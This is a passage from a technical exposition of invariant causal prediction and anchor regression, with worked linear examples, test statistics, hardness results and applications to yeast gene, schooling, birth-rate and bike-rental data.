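The assumption isn't stated in terms of causes, but in a linear structural equation model the causal parents of $Y$ satisfy it as long as nobody intervenes on $Y$ itself, because interventions on other variables don't change the equation for $Y$. These interventions can fix a variable at some value, shift it or make it noisier, and the analyst doesn't need to know which variables they changed.

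Indirect causes often fail the requirement. If $X_1$ affects $Y$ only through $X_2$, an intervention on $X_2$ can change the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$. The toxin example also violates the assumption, because the noise in $Y$ has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. ICP would therefore find no causes in that example.

More than one subset can satisfy the assumption. With a single environment and normally distributed variables, every subset does, because there is no second environment in which the coefficients could differ. Finding an invariant subset is therefore not enough to identify the causes.

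### Testing every subset

ICP deals with this ambiguity by reporting only what all the candidates have in common:

1. For each of the $2^p$ subsets $S$, including the empty one, test at level $\alpha$ (say 5%) the hypothesis that a regression of $Y$ on $S$ has the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in every environment.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Output $\hat S$, the variables that appear in every subset kept. If the test rejects every subset, output the empty set.

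With a valid test, the output lies within $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and the proof takes two lines. If the test accepts $S^*$, the intersection of the accepted subsets cannot contain anything outside $S^*$. The hypothesis is true for $S^*$, and a valid test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, so

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \;\ge\; P(\text{the test accepts } S^*) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

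Running thousands of tests normally calls for a correction, because each test adds another chance of error. ICP needs no such correction across subsets, because it can include a variable that isn't a cause only if it rejects $S^*$. Accepting a subset that isn't invariant can only remove variables from the output. However, ICP often leaves out real causes.

The same reasoning gives confidence intervals for the strength of each effect. Every accepted subset has an ordinary confidence region for its coefficients, and ICP takes the union of these regions. The union can miss the true coefficients only if the test rejects $S^*$ or the region for $S^*$ doesn't contain them. Each happens with probability at most $\alpha$, so the union contains the true coefficients with probability at least $1-2\alpha$.

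### An example with one cause and one effect

Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ an effect of it:

$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2,$$

where both noises have variance 1. The variance of $X_1$ is 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B. With unlimited data, the four possible regressions give the following results.

| Subset | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Error variance in A | Error variance in B | Test |
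|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 2 | 5 | rejects |
| $\{X_1\}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | accepts |
| $\{X_2\}$ | 2/3 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 5/6 | rejects |
| $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | accepts |

The two accepted subsets have only $X_1$ in common, so ICP correctly outputs $\{X_1\}$. The larger subset, $\{X_1, X_2\}$, is just as invariant because $X_2$ responds to $Y$ in the same way in every environment, and it predicts $Y$ with half the error. ICP leaves $X_2$ out only because $\{X_1\}$ is invariant without it.

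We now add an environment C, in which someone intervenes on $X_2$ by raising the variance of its noise from 1 to 4, while $X_1$ has variance 1 as in A. The best weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ become 4/5 and 1/5, and the error variance becomes 4/5, so the test rejects $\{X_1, X_2\}$ as well. The output is still $\{X_1\}$, but the coefficient of $X_1$ can now only be 1, whereas with A and B alone it could have been 1 or 1/2, depending on which accepted subset was the true one.

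Environment C can't replace B, however. The variance of $Y$ is 2 in both A and C, so with data from only those two, the empty set passes the test and the output is empty. An intervention on an effect of $Y$ can rule out that variable as a cause, but it doesn't identify the causes.

### Two ways to run the test

With real data, coefficients always differ slightly between environments, so the test checks whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. Peters and colleagues propose two versions of the test.

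Method I takes each environment in turn, fits a least-squares regression on the data from all the others, and uses it to predict $Y$ in the one it left out. Let $D$ be the list of prediction errors, $n_e$ the number of observations in the environment left out, $n_{-e}$ the number in the rest, and $\hat\sigma^2$ the error variance in the rest. The test statistic is

$$T = \frac{1}{n_e\,\hat\sigma^2}\; D^\top V^{-1} D, \qquad V = I + X_{e}(X_{-e}^\top X_{-e})^{-1}X_{e}^\top,$$

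where $X_e$ and $X_{-e}$ hold the values of the variables in $S$, plus a constant, in the two parts of the data. The identity matrix $I$ in $V$ accounts for fresh noise, and the other term accounts for uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. If the subset is invariant and the noise is normal, $T$ follows an F distribution. Its two degrees of freedom are $n_e$ and $n_{-e}-k-1$, where $k$ is the number of variables in $S$. The test rejects the subset if $T$ is implausibly large for any environment, using a threshold of $\alpha$ divided by the number of environments. Econometricians have used this test since 1960 to check whether a regression changes between two periods. It is slow on large samples and hard to extend to yes-or-no targets.

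Method II fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and fitted values. For each environment, a t-test checks whether the residuals have the same mean there as elsewhere, and an F-test checks whether they have the same variance. This is faster and also works for logistic regression, but it doesn't account for the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

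Residuals can differ only slightly between environments even when a subset is clearly not invariant. In the example above, pooling equal amounts of data from A and B gives a coefficient of 7/9 on $X_2$ and residual variances of about 0.70 and 0.85. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly a thousand observations per environment. If the test misses it, $\{X_2\}$ is accepted, and the output is empty because $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1\}$ have no variable in common.

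Two environments can differ in how $Y$ depends on $X$ and still have the same distribution of residuals. Suppose that $Y$ is $2X$ plus noise in one environment and $-X$ plus noise in the other, with $X$ distributed symmetrically around zero. The pooled slope is 0.5, and the residuals are $1.5X$ plus noise and $-1.5X$ plus noise, which have the same distribution. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) describe this weakness in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* and note that such cases can be caught by also checking whether the residuals are correlated with the input within each environment.

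### Simulations, yeast genes and college degrees

Peters and colleagues compared ICP with other methods on data from random linear models with 5 to 40 variables. They simulated 1,000 data sets in each of 100 settings, and each data set had 100 to 500 observations without interventions and 100 to 500 with them. ICP, using Method I, kept the rate of naming a false cause within the intended 5%, and often below it. The rate reached 40% or more for every other method, including ordinary regression and several algorithms for inferring causal graphs. ICP stayed within 5% even though some interventions could fall on the target, which would violate the method's assumption.

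How often each method found exactly the right set also matters, because a method that always returned the empty set would never name a false cause. ICP did this best in 23 settings, while LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers causal directions from noise that isn't normally distributed, did best in 54. ICP's advantages are that it rarely names a false cause, that the probability of this error has a known limit, and that it doesn't require knowing where the interventions took place.

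The yeast experiment is a harder test because the researchers could check their predictions against real interventions. Biologists had measured the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Peters and colleagues used the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. To predict whether gene A affects gene B, they left out the strain without A, about a third of the other strains, and any strain without B. They counted the prediction as correct if B's activity in the strain without A fell within the highest or lowest 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. By this standard, a random guess is right 9.2% of the time.

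Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen could check eight of the effects that ICP predicted, and six were correct. Guessing would do that well about once in 70,000 attempts. Each competing method got one or two of its top eight predictions right. ICP's score depended on some of the settings. Choosing candidate genes by a different method gave 5 correct out of 8, and loosening a rule about how well the best subset had to fit the data gave 9 out of 21.

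This is good evidence that invariance carries information about causes, but weaker evidence for the guarantee. The significance level was set so that the chance of even one false cause in the whole analysis would be at most 1%, yet two of the eight predictions failed, even under lenient scoring that counted indirect effects as correct. Peters and colleagues suggest several explanations for the failures, including hidden variables, nonlinear relations, side effects of the deletions and true effects that the scoring missed. The search also considered only ten candidate causes for each gene and subsets of at most three, so it could have missed some of the real causes.

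In their last example, Peters and colleagues had no experimental data. They used records of 4,739 American high-school pupils, with 13 attributes each, to ask what causes a pupil to earn a bachelor's degree. They created two environments by splitting the pupils by whether they lived more or less than 10 miles from a four-year college. Such a split is valid if the splitting variable is not an effect of the target and influences the target only through the measured variables.

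Of the 8,192 possible subsets, 1,565 passed the test. Only two of the 90% confidence intervals excluded zero. A higher score on achievement tests made a degree more likely, and having a father without a college degree made it less likely. Both findings are plausible but could not be checked. The assumption that distance has no direct influence on getting a degree is also doubtful, because a pupil who can live at home may find college cheaper. Peters and colleagues argue that a direct influence usually reduces power without leading to false conclusions, since it should make every subset fail. Here 1,565 subsets passed, so either the direct influence is negligible or the test was too weak to detect it.

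### When the environments are too alike

The most common complaint about ICP is that its output can be empty. This happens whenever the environments don't differ enough for the test to reject the empty set, and often when they differ in unhelpful ways, as A and C do. Defenders reply that an empty answer is correct if the data can't distinguish causes from other variables. In principle, adding environments can only help, because with unlimited data each new one can rule out subsets but never the true one.

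Peters and colleagues also prove that certain interventions are enough to identify every parent of $Y$ in a linear model with normal noise. One can intervene separately on each variable other than $Y$, either fixing it at a value different from its usual mean or changing its noise. A single second environment also suffices if the noise of all these variables changes at once by random factors. Even one intervention is enough if it affects a parent that every other parent of $Y$ influences directly, and the coefficients don't happen to cancel out.

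ICP can miss causes even after many interventions if their effects cancel. Suppose that $Y$ is $X_2 + X_3$ plus noise, that $X_2$ is noise with mean zero, and that $X_3$ is $-X_2$ plus noise with the same distribution as $X_2$. The effect of $X_2$ on $Y$ through $X_3$ exactly offsets its direct effect. Setting $X_2$ to zero in one experiment and $X_3$ to zero in another leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged in both, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP finds neither cause. Exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by chance, but near-cancellation has much the same effect in a finite sample.

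Few data sets include an intervention on every variable. Bühlmann says that the theorem's conditions cover far from all the cases in which ICP can find the causes, and that the intersection may often be conservative.

### Hidden causes and interventions on the target

ICP's guarantee still holds when unmeasured variables affect the target $Y$, provided that they are unrelated to its measured parents and that nobody intervenes on them. But if an unmeasured variable confounds $Y$ and one of its parents by affecting both, the parents may no longer form an invariant subset, and the two-line proof fails.

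Peters and colleagues prove that even then, with unlimited data and no exact cancellations, the output contains only direct or indirect causes of $Y$, never its effects. For example, suppose the environment changes $X_1$, which affects $X_2$, which affects $Y$, and an unmeasured variable affects both $X_2$ and $Y$. The subset $\{X_2\}$ is not invariant, but $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ are, so ICP outputs $X_1$. That is wrong if one wants direct causes, but $X_1$ does influence $Y$. If someone intervenes on $Y$ itself, no subset is invariant and the output is empty.

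The reply is weaker when data are limited. A test may reject the true parents of $Y$ because of slight confounding and accept another subset of variables that happens to look stable but may include an effect of $Y$.

The test can also be modified to allow for interventions on the target or for confounding. If interventions may have affected the target in at most a few environments, one can accept a subset if it is invariant after some set of that many environments is left out. To allow for confounding, one can drop the requirement that the noise be independent of the variables in the subset and require only that, for some $\gamma$, $Y - X\gamma$ have the same distribution in every environment. The guarantee still holds, but regression no longer finds the right $\gamma$. Peters and colleagues suggest trying values over a grid, but this soon becomes impractical because the number of grid points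 grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Nonlinear relations

If the true relations are curved, a linear test can reject the real causes and accept something else. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give an example in which this puts an effect of $Y$ in the output. The environment changes $X_1$, and

$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + \tfrac12 X_1^2 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow \tfrac12 X_1^2 - X_1 + Y + N_2,$$

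where both noises are normal with the same variance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $X_2 = X_1^2 + N_Y + N_2$, so that

$$Y - X_1 - \tfrac12 X_2 = \tfrac12 (N_Y - N_2).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $X_1$ and has the same distribution in every environment, so a linear regression on both variables is invariant. No other subset of the variables gives an invariant regression, so linear ICP outputs the effect $X_2$ along with the cause. This failure requires carefully chosen functions. A milder failure, in which linear ICP selects an indirect cause, is easier to produce.

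Heinze-Deml and colleagues replace the linear hypothesis with the more general one that the target is independent of the environment given the variables in $S$. The environment can then also be continuous, such as time. The intersection and the proof stay the same, but the test becomes much harder. For continuous variables, no useful test of conditional independence has a guaranteed error rate without further assumptions, so the 5% error bound may not hold.

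They tried six kinds of test on simulated data from a network of six variables. The rate of false causes stayed close to or below 5% for all of them, though partly because some errors cancelled out by chance. The tests often missed real causes. The researchers scored each output by its overlap with the true set, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The best average score was about a third when the target had one parent and about a tenth when it had three. A simple approach, much like Method II, did consistently well. It fits one nonlinear regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same location and spread in every environment.

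Their real example uses United Nations data on birth rates in many countries over several decades, with nine possible causes and the continent as the environment. Three subsets of the possible causes passed the test. One contained only the death rate of children under five. The others contained the infant death rate together with various economic measures or the share of people living in cities. No variable appears in all three, so the output was empty, even though every subset contained a measure of child mortality. The two death rates are so closely correlated that either can replace the other.

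Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore also report "defining sets". A defining set is a group of variables that includes at least one member of every accepted subset and would no longer do so if any variable were removed. The set of true causes is accepted with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and when it is, every defining set contains at least one cause. The birth-rate data gave seven defining sets, the smallest of which contained only the two death rates. Defining sets can therefore provide useful information when the method's output is empty, with the same guarantee.

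They also predicted how birth rates changed between 1973 and 2008 on a continent whose data they had left out. They compared ICP with a random forest, a standard prediction method, that used all nine variables. Intervals meant to contain the true change 80% of the time did so 88% of the time with ICP and 61% with the random forest, partly because ICP's intervals were usually much wider. Interpreting the results causally also requires assuming that a continent affects birth rates only through the nine variables, which don't include attitudes to family size. The researchers say this assumption is debatable.

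### Choosing the most predictive invariant subset

An alternative to intersecting the invariant subsets is to choose the one that predicts best. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, do this with a method called EILLS, which minimizes

$$\sum_{e}\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e-\beta^\top X^e)^2\big] \;+\; \gamma\sum_{j:\,\beta_j\neq 0}\;\sum_{e}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e-\beta^\top X^e)\,X^e_j\big]\Big)^2$$

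over the coefficients $\beta$. The expression before the plus sign is the ordinary squared error. The rest is a penalty for using any variable that is correlated with the prediction errors in some environment. If such a correlation exists, a different coefficient would have been better there. With a large enough $\gamma$, EILLS uses only subsets whose best coefficients are the same in every environment, and among these it picks the one with the smallest error.

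The difference from ICP shows up in the example with one cause and one effect, again with unlimited data.

| Environments | What changes | Invariant subsets | ICP outputs | EILLS uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Variance of $X_1$ | $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ and $X_2$ |
| A and C | Noise in $X_2$ | Empty, $\{X_1\}$ | nothing | $X_1$ |
| A, B and C | Both | $\{X_1\}$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ |

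EILLS finds the cause from A and C, where ICP finds nothing. But with A and B it includes the effect, because nothing in those data rules it out. Fan and colleagues prove that EILLS finds the right coefficients if every subset that contains a variable correlated with the noise in $Y$ has different best coefficients in at least two environments. Two environments can be enough to meet this condition. When it holds, the error shrinks with the sample size as fast as in ordinary linear regression. They fairly criticize ICP for lacking a comparable guarantee of finding the causes, but ICP doesn't need their condition to avoid selecting false ones.

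The condition can also fail by coincidence. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, give a case in which $X_2$ is half of $Y$ plus noise in one environment and twice $Y$ plus noise in the other. If $Y$ and the noise both have variance 1, the best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is 0.4 in both environments. A method that compares only coefficients would treat $X_2$ as an invariant predictor. ICP would also compare the error variances, which are 0.8 and 0.2, and reject $X_2$.

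### The cost of the search

The number of subsets doubles with each added variable. The schooling data had 13 variables and so 8,192 subsets, while 30 variables would give more than a billion. A useful answer usually requires testing all of them. ICP can stop early if the empty set passes or if two accepted subsets have no variables in common, because the output will then be empty whatever the remaining tests find.

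Peters and colleagues suggest either assuming that $Y$ has at most a few causes and testing only small subsets, or first narrowing down the variables with an ordinary regression method. If this selection keeps all the true causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the guarantee drops only to $1-2\alpha$. Both shortcuts add an assumption that the data may not satisfy. EILLS also needs a search that grows exponentially to find its minimum for certain, because its penalty depends on which coefficients are exactly zero.

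Gu and colleagues proved that no algorithm is likely to avoid this amount of computation in general. They considered a simplified problem, which is to decide, from the exact variances and covariances in two environments, whether any subset of variables has best linear coefficients that are the same in both and not all zero. They showed that a famous logic puzzle can be translated into this problem. The puzzle is to decide whether each statement in a list can be marked true or false so that a long series of conditions, each involving three of the statements, all hold. The puzzle is NP-hard, so a fast method for either problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

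The question stays hard when the data meet the condition that Fan and colleagues require, and also under the stricter kind of invariance that ICP tests. Approximation doesn't help in general either. Gu and colleagues show that any fast algorithm for invariance will in some cases have an error that shrinks arbitrarily slowly as the data grow. Choosing the best small set of predictors is also a hard problem, but fast methods such as the lasso still give reasonable predictions there. The hardness results for invariance concern the worst case and don't show that a typical problem with 30 variables is too hard to solve.

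Gu and colleagues propose a compromise that minimizes the pooled squared error plus a penalty of

$$\gamma \sum_j w_j\,|\beta_j|.$$

The weight $w_j$ is larger the more the predictions could vary between environments when the model uses variable $j$. At $\gamma = 0$ the method is ordinary regression, and a large $\gamma$ gives the invariant solution if the weights are good enough. At intermediate values, the model relies less on unstable variables without dropping them, which may suit someone who expects moderate changes and doesn't want to lose all of those variables' predictive value. Good weights are quick to compute only if the variables have a suitably simple structure.

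### Variables that mean something

All of these methods choose among measured variables, so they can find a cause only if it was measured. That is reasonable for gene activity or test scores. But in a photograph the variables are pixels, and the same pixel may show a cow in one picture and grass in the next. No subset of pixels is likely to have a stable relation to the label, even if the animal's shape does.

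Fan et al. and Gu et al. both explain the idea with cows and camels, but they start with the animal's shape and the background's colour as separate variables. In Fan et al., an imaginary "oracle" supplies these variables. One could run ICP on the features that a trained network computes, but if each feature mixes the animal with its background, selecting a subset of features won't separate the two. Arjovsky et al. instead tried to make the network learn features whose relation to the label is invariant.

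## From finding causes to predicting well: transfer learning and anchor regression

A variable can be a reliable predictor without being a cause. In the example with one cause and one effect, ICP left out the effect $X_2$ even when $X_2$ responded to $Y$ in the same way in every environment and including it would have halved the error. Leaving it out is right for finding causes, but it makes predictions less accurate. Two papers kept ICP's setting but made prediction the goal. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proposed using the invariant subset that predicts best. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, gave up exact invariance and let the analyst decide how large a shift to prepare for.

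### The invariant subset that predicts best

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues want to predict $Y$ in a new environment from which they have no labelled examples. They assume that for some subset $S$ of the variables, the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in all the training environments and in the new one. The training data can test this assumption only for the training environments. They believe that nothing useful can be said about a new environment without such an assumption. They also assume that the relation between $X_S$ and $Y$ is linear, mostly to keep the problem manageable.

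As in ICP, the causal parents of $Y$ qualify if nobody intervenes on $Y$, but other subsets may too. Given any one of them, the proposed predictor is the average of $Y$ given the variables in $S$, written $f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$. The main theorem says that no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error:

$$f_S \in \arg\min_f \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big],$$

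where $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution in which $Y$ depends on $X_S$ as it did in training (apart from a technical condition on densities).

To prove this, take any rival predictor $f$ and any distribution $Q$ in $\mathcal{P}$. Let $P$ be the distribution that keeps the joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$ from $Q$ but makes all the other variables independent of them. $P$ also belongs to $\mathcal{P}$. Under $P$ the other variables carry no information about $Y$, so the rival's error is at least as large as that of $f_S$. The error of $f_S$ is the same under $P$ as under $Q$, so the rival's worst-case error over $\mathcal{P}$ is at least as large as that of $f_S$.

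The proof works because $\mathcal{P}$ includes environments in which every variable outside $S$ has become useless. If such environments are unlikely, the theorem gives little reason to drop those variables. Suppose that

$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow gY + N_2,$$

where $X_1$ and both noises have variance 1, and the strength $g$ of the effect varies between environments. With $g = 0.5$ in one training environment and 1.5 in the other, pooled least squares puts a weight of 0.6 on $X_1$ and 0.4 on $X_2$. If $g$ has mean 1 and variance $\Sigma^2$ across new environments, the pooled rule has an average error of $0.52 + 0.32\,\Sigma^2$, while $X_1$ alone always has an error of 1. The invariant predictor wins on average only if $\Sigma^2$ exceeds 1.5, which is six times the variance of $g$ in training.

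Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove, for models like this one, that the invariant predictor does at least as well on average as pooling when $g$ averages zero across environments, and does better when the average is not zero but $g$ varies enough. This advantage depends on having few training environments. With many representative environments, pooled least squares minimizes the average error over environments by construction, so another linear rule can improve only on its worst-case error.

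### Searching for the subset

In practice $S$ is unknown, so the method has to find it. It tests every subset much as ICP does, by fitting a pooled regression and comparing the residuals between environments, but it compares them on held-out examples. For normally distributed data it compares the variances of the residuals, and otherwise it tests whether the residuals are independent of the environment's label. It keeps a subset if the p-value is above a threshold $\delta$, usually 0.05. It then uses the kept subset with the smallest error on held-out examples, whereas ICP intersects the subsets it keeps.

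If all the environments are identical, this method therefore uses every variable, whereas ICP returns the empty set. The threshold $\delta$ controls how strict the test for invariance is. When $\delta$ is zero, every subset passes and the result is ordinary pooled regression.

Like EILLS, the search can keep an effect of $Y$ as a predictor if nothing in the training data rules it out. In simulations by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, it usually did so when the training data included no interventions on that effect.

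In another simulation, with three causes and three effects of $Y$, the search did as well as a regression on the true causes once it had more than five training environments. An exhaustive search over ten variables took about 1.6 seconds. For 30 variables, the researchers used a greedy search that adds or removes one variable at a time. It took 1.2 seconds but is not guaranteed to find an invariant subset.

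They then used the yeast data from Peters and colleagues, with the same two environments (ordinary samples and deletion strains). For each target gene, they selected ten predictors with the lasso. They held out a strain that lacked one of those ten genes, ran the subset search on the remaining data, and predicted the target's activity in the held-out strain. The deleted gene was a cause of the target in 39 of these problems, and in another 269 its activity was strongly correlated with the target's but it was not a cause.

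Pooled regression did well on the 39 causal problems and badly on the 269 non-causal ones, where it relied on a correlation that the deletion had broken. Always predicting the target's average activity did comparatively well on the non-causal problems. The invariant subset gave reasonable predictions in both groups and made fewer severe errors than pooled regression on the non-causal problems. Its results were comparable to those of a regression that used only predictors known in advance to be reliable.

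This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the 269 problems to be difficult for pooling. They also sorted the problems by the ICP study's criterion, which depends on how strongly the target reacted in the held-out strain itself. It isn't surprising, then, that the average did well where the target had hardly reacted. On a standard data set about schools, their method did about as well as pooling. They suggest the schools were too similar for invariance to matter.

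Dropping unstable variables also discards useful information when some labelled examples from the new environment are available. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues then treat the unstable variables as missing data in all the other environments. Those environments still help to estimate how $Y$ depends on the stable variables, but only data from the new environment are used to estimate how the unstable variables behave there. In simulations, this method usually predicted better than a regression fitted to the new environment alone, and was otherwise only slightly worse. They offer no guarantee for the method.

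### When no subset is invariant

A hidden common cause can prevent the search for causes from finding any. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) describe a medical example in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. Vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, should have that effect in every hospital. But doctors give them to severely ill patients, so patients who receive them die more often. The strength of that association depends on each hospital's treatment policy.

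A simple model has the same structure:

$$X \leftarrow A + H, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + H + N.$$

$A$, $H$ and the noise $N$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. $H$ is hidden. $A$, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues call an anchor, is a source of variation that the analyst observes in training, such as the hospital. The causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1.

Suppose two hospitals of equal size have $A = -1$ and $A = 1$. Substituting $H = X - A$ gives $Y = 2X - A + N$. Within each hospital, the regression of $Y$ on $X$ has a slope of 2, because a patient with a high $X$ for that hospital also has a high $H$. The intercept is 1 in the first hospital and −1 in the second, so $\{X\}$ is not invariant. The empty set isn't invariant either, because the average of $Y$ differs between the hospitals.

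$X$ and $Y$ both average −1 in the first hospital and 1 in the second, so a line through the two averages has a slope of 1, which is the causal effect. $H$ has the same average in both hospitals, so it does not affect this slope. Pooled least squares mixes the differences within hospitals with the differences between them and gives a slope of 1.5.

Anchor regression lets the analyst choose the mixture. Write $R = Y - bX$ for the prediction error with coefficient $b$. The method minimizes

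$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid A])^2\big] \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[R \mid A])^2\big].$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[R \mid A]$ is the part of the error that the anchor explains. If $A$ is the hospital, this part is each hospital's average error. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how heavily the method penalizes that part relative to the rest. At $\gamma = 1$ the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares.

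In the example, $R = (1-b)A + (2-b)H + N$, and the objective becomes $(2-b)^2 + 1 + \gamma(1-b)^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b = \frac{2+\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

This is 2 at $\gamma = 0$, 1.5 at $\gamma = 1$, and approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows.

Anchor regression is easy to compute even with many variables. It multiplies the part of $X$ and $Y$ that the anchor explains by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, which here moves the hospital averages further apart, and then runs least squares on the altered data. *Anchor Data Augmentation* (2023) uses the same idea to create more training examples for other regression methods.

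### How large a shift to prepare for

The penalty has an exact meaning. Suppose that in use $X$ no longer varies with $A$ and instead shifts by a fixed amount $t$, so that $X \leftarrow t + H$. The expected squared error is then

$$(1-b)^2t^2 + (2-b)^2 + 1.$$

Among all shifts with $t^2 \le \gamma$, the error is largest at $t^2 = \gamma$, where it equals the anchor objective. Minimizing the objective therefore minimizes the worst-case error over these shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove for linear structural equation models in general that anchor regression has the lowest worst-case error over shifts in the directions in which $A$ moved the variables in training, up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large. Least squares already protects against shifts as large as those in the training data.

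The table gives the error of four coefficients when $A$ has a different variance in use than it had in training.

| Variance of $A$ in use | $b = 2$ ($\gamma = 0$) | $b = 1.5$ (least squares) | $b = 1.17$ ($\gamma = 5$) | $b = 1$ (causal effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 2 |
| 1, as in training | 2 | 1.5 | 1.72 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.83 | 2 |
| 25 | 26 | 7.5 | 2.39 | 2 |

The causal coefficient has an error of 2 however much $A$ varies. Least squares does better when the variance of $A$ is below 3, but much worse when it is 25. More generally, anchor regression in this example beats the causal coefficient until the variance reaches $1 + 2\gamma$, which is more than twice the variance it was tuned for.

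Bühlmann describes the causal coefficients as those that minimize the worst-case error over all perturbations, however strong, that neither act on $Y$ directly nor change how $X$ produces $Y$. This makes causal predictors safe against strong perturbations, but real perturbations are seldom unlimited. If only moderate ones are expected, a different predictor can be more accurate.

### Shifts that the causal effect does not cover

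The causal coefficient is also safe only against shifts in $X$. Suppose that the anchor acts on the hidden variable instead:

$$H \leftarrow A + N_H, \qquad X \leftarrow H + N_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + H + N_Y,$$

again with all variances equal to 1. Each unit of change in $H$ now changes $X$ by one and $Y$ by two, so a coefficient of 2 follows the shift exactly. If $H$ shifts by $t$, the error is 2 for $b = 2$ and $t^2 + 2$ for the causal coefficient, $b = 1$. At $t = 5$ that is 2 against 27. Anchor regression moves towards 2 as $\gamma$ grows, away from the causal effect. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a similar example, in which least squares beats the true causal effect at every strength of shift.

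The analyst doesn't have to know whether the anchor acts on $X$, on $H$ or on $Y$ itself. The anchor only has to be a source of variation that none of these variables influences. Economists require much more of an instrumental variable, which may affect $Y$ only through $X$. If the anchor is a valid instrument, a very large $\gamma$ recovers the causal effect. If it isn't, the coefficients no longer have a causal interpretation, but the guarantee about shifts still holds.

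Comparing the solutions at different values of $\gamma$ can also reveal confounding. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if the solutions at $\gamma = 0$ and at very large $\gamma$ agree, all the solutions in between are the same too. Under some further conditions, the shared coefficients are causal effects. In the two-hospital example, the solutions are 2 and 1, and this difference is a clear sign of a problem such as confounding.

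The guarantee covers only shifts, meaning amounts added to variables, and anchor regression detects differences between environments only through their averages. In the toxin example, all the variables have mean zero in both training environments, so every rule has an average error of zero in each, and anchor regression returns the same weights as least squares for any $\gamma$. The guarantee also doesn't cover reversing the instrument's scale, because that changes a coefficient.

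Rothenhäusler and colleagues ran into this limitation in their data on gene activity in 13 human tissues. Tissue was an obvious choice of anchor, but normalization had already given each gene the same average in every tissue, so they had to use other information about the samples as the anchor.

### Predicting bike rentals

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. Demand changes a lot from day to day for reasons other than the weather, so they used the date as the anchor, with one level per day. They divided the data into five consecutive blocks and predicted each block with a model trained on the other four.

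The comparison used each method's average squared error on each held-out day. At the 90th percentile, which the error exceeds on one day in ten, the best $\gamma$ was about 2, and anchor regression's error was 10% lower than that of least squares. At the 5th percentile, which reflects the easiest days, the best $\gamma$ was about 0.35. Larger values of $\gamma$ helped on the worst days and slightly hurt on the best ones, as the theory predicts.

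A 10% gain on bad days is modest, and it may be slightly overstated because the researchers appear to have chosen $\gamma$ on the same held-out days they used to measure the gain.

Choosing $\gamma$ is difficult in any application because the training data don't show how large future shifts will be. For normally distributed data, a formula links $\gamma$ to a percentile of the error ($\gamma$ is about 3.8 for the 95th percentile with a single anchor variable), but Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against relying on it. They recommend holding out whole levels of the anchor, such as entire days, and choosing the $\gamma$ with the smallest error at the percentile one cares about. This works if future days differ from past ones much as past days differ from each other.

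Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, avoid choosing $\gamma$ by hand. They show that anchor regression is closely connected to K-class estimators, which econometricians have used since the 1950s. Their method, the PULSE, is for cases with a valid instrument. Among the coefficients that the data don't rule out as the causal effect, it picks those that predict best. In simulations, its estimates varied less than its competitors', and it did better in several settings, including some with weak instruments.

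### Unmeasured anchors and curved relations

Analysts often have only a rough measure of the thing that varies, such as income as a stand-in for living conditions. Noise in the measure weakens the protection. In the two-hospital example, suppose the analyst observes $A$ plus noise of variance 1 instead of $A$ itself. The noisy version explains only half as much of the error, so setting $\gamma$ to 5 protects only against shifts up to $t^2 = 3$. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) show how to obtain worst-case guarantees from such stand-ins.

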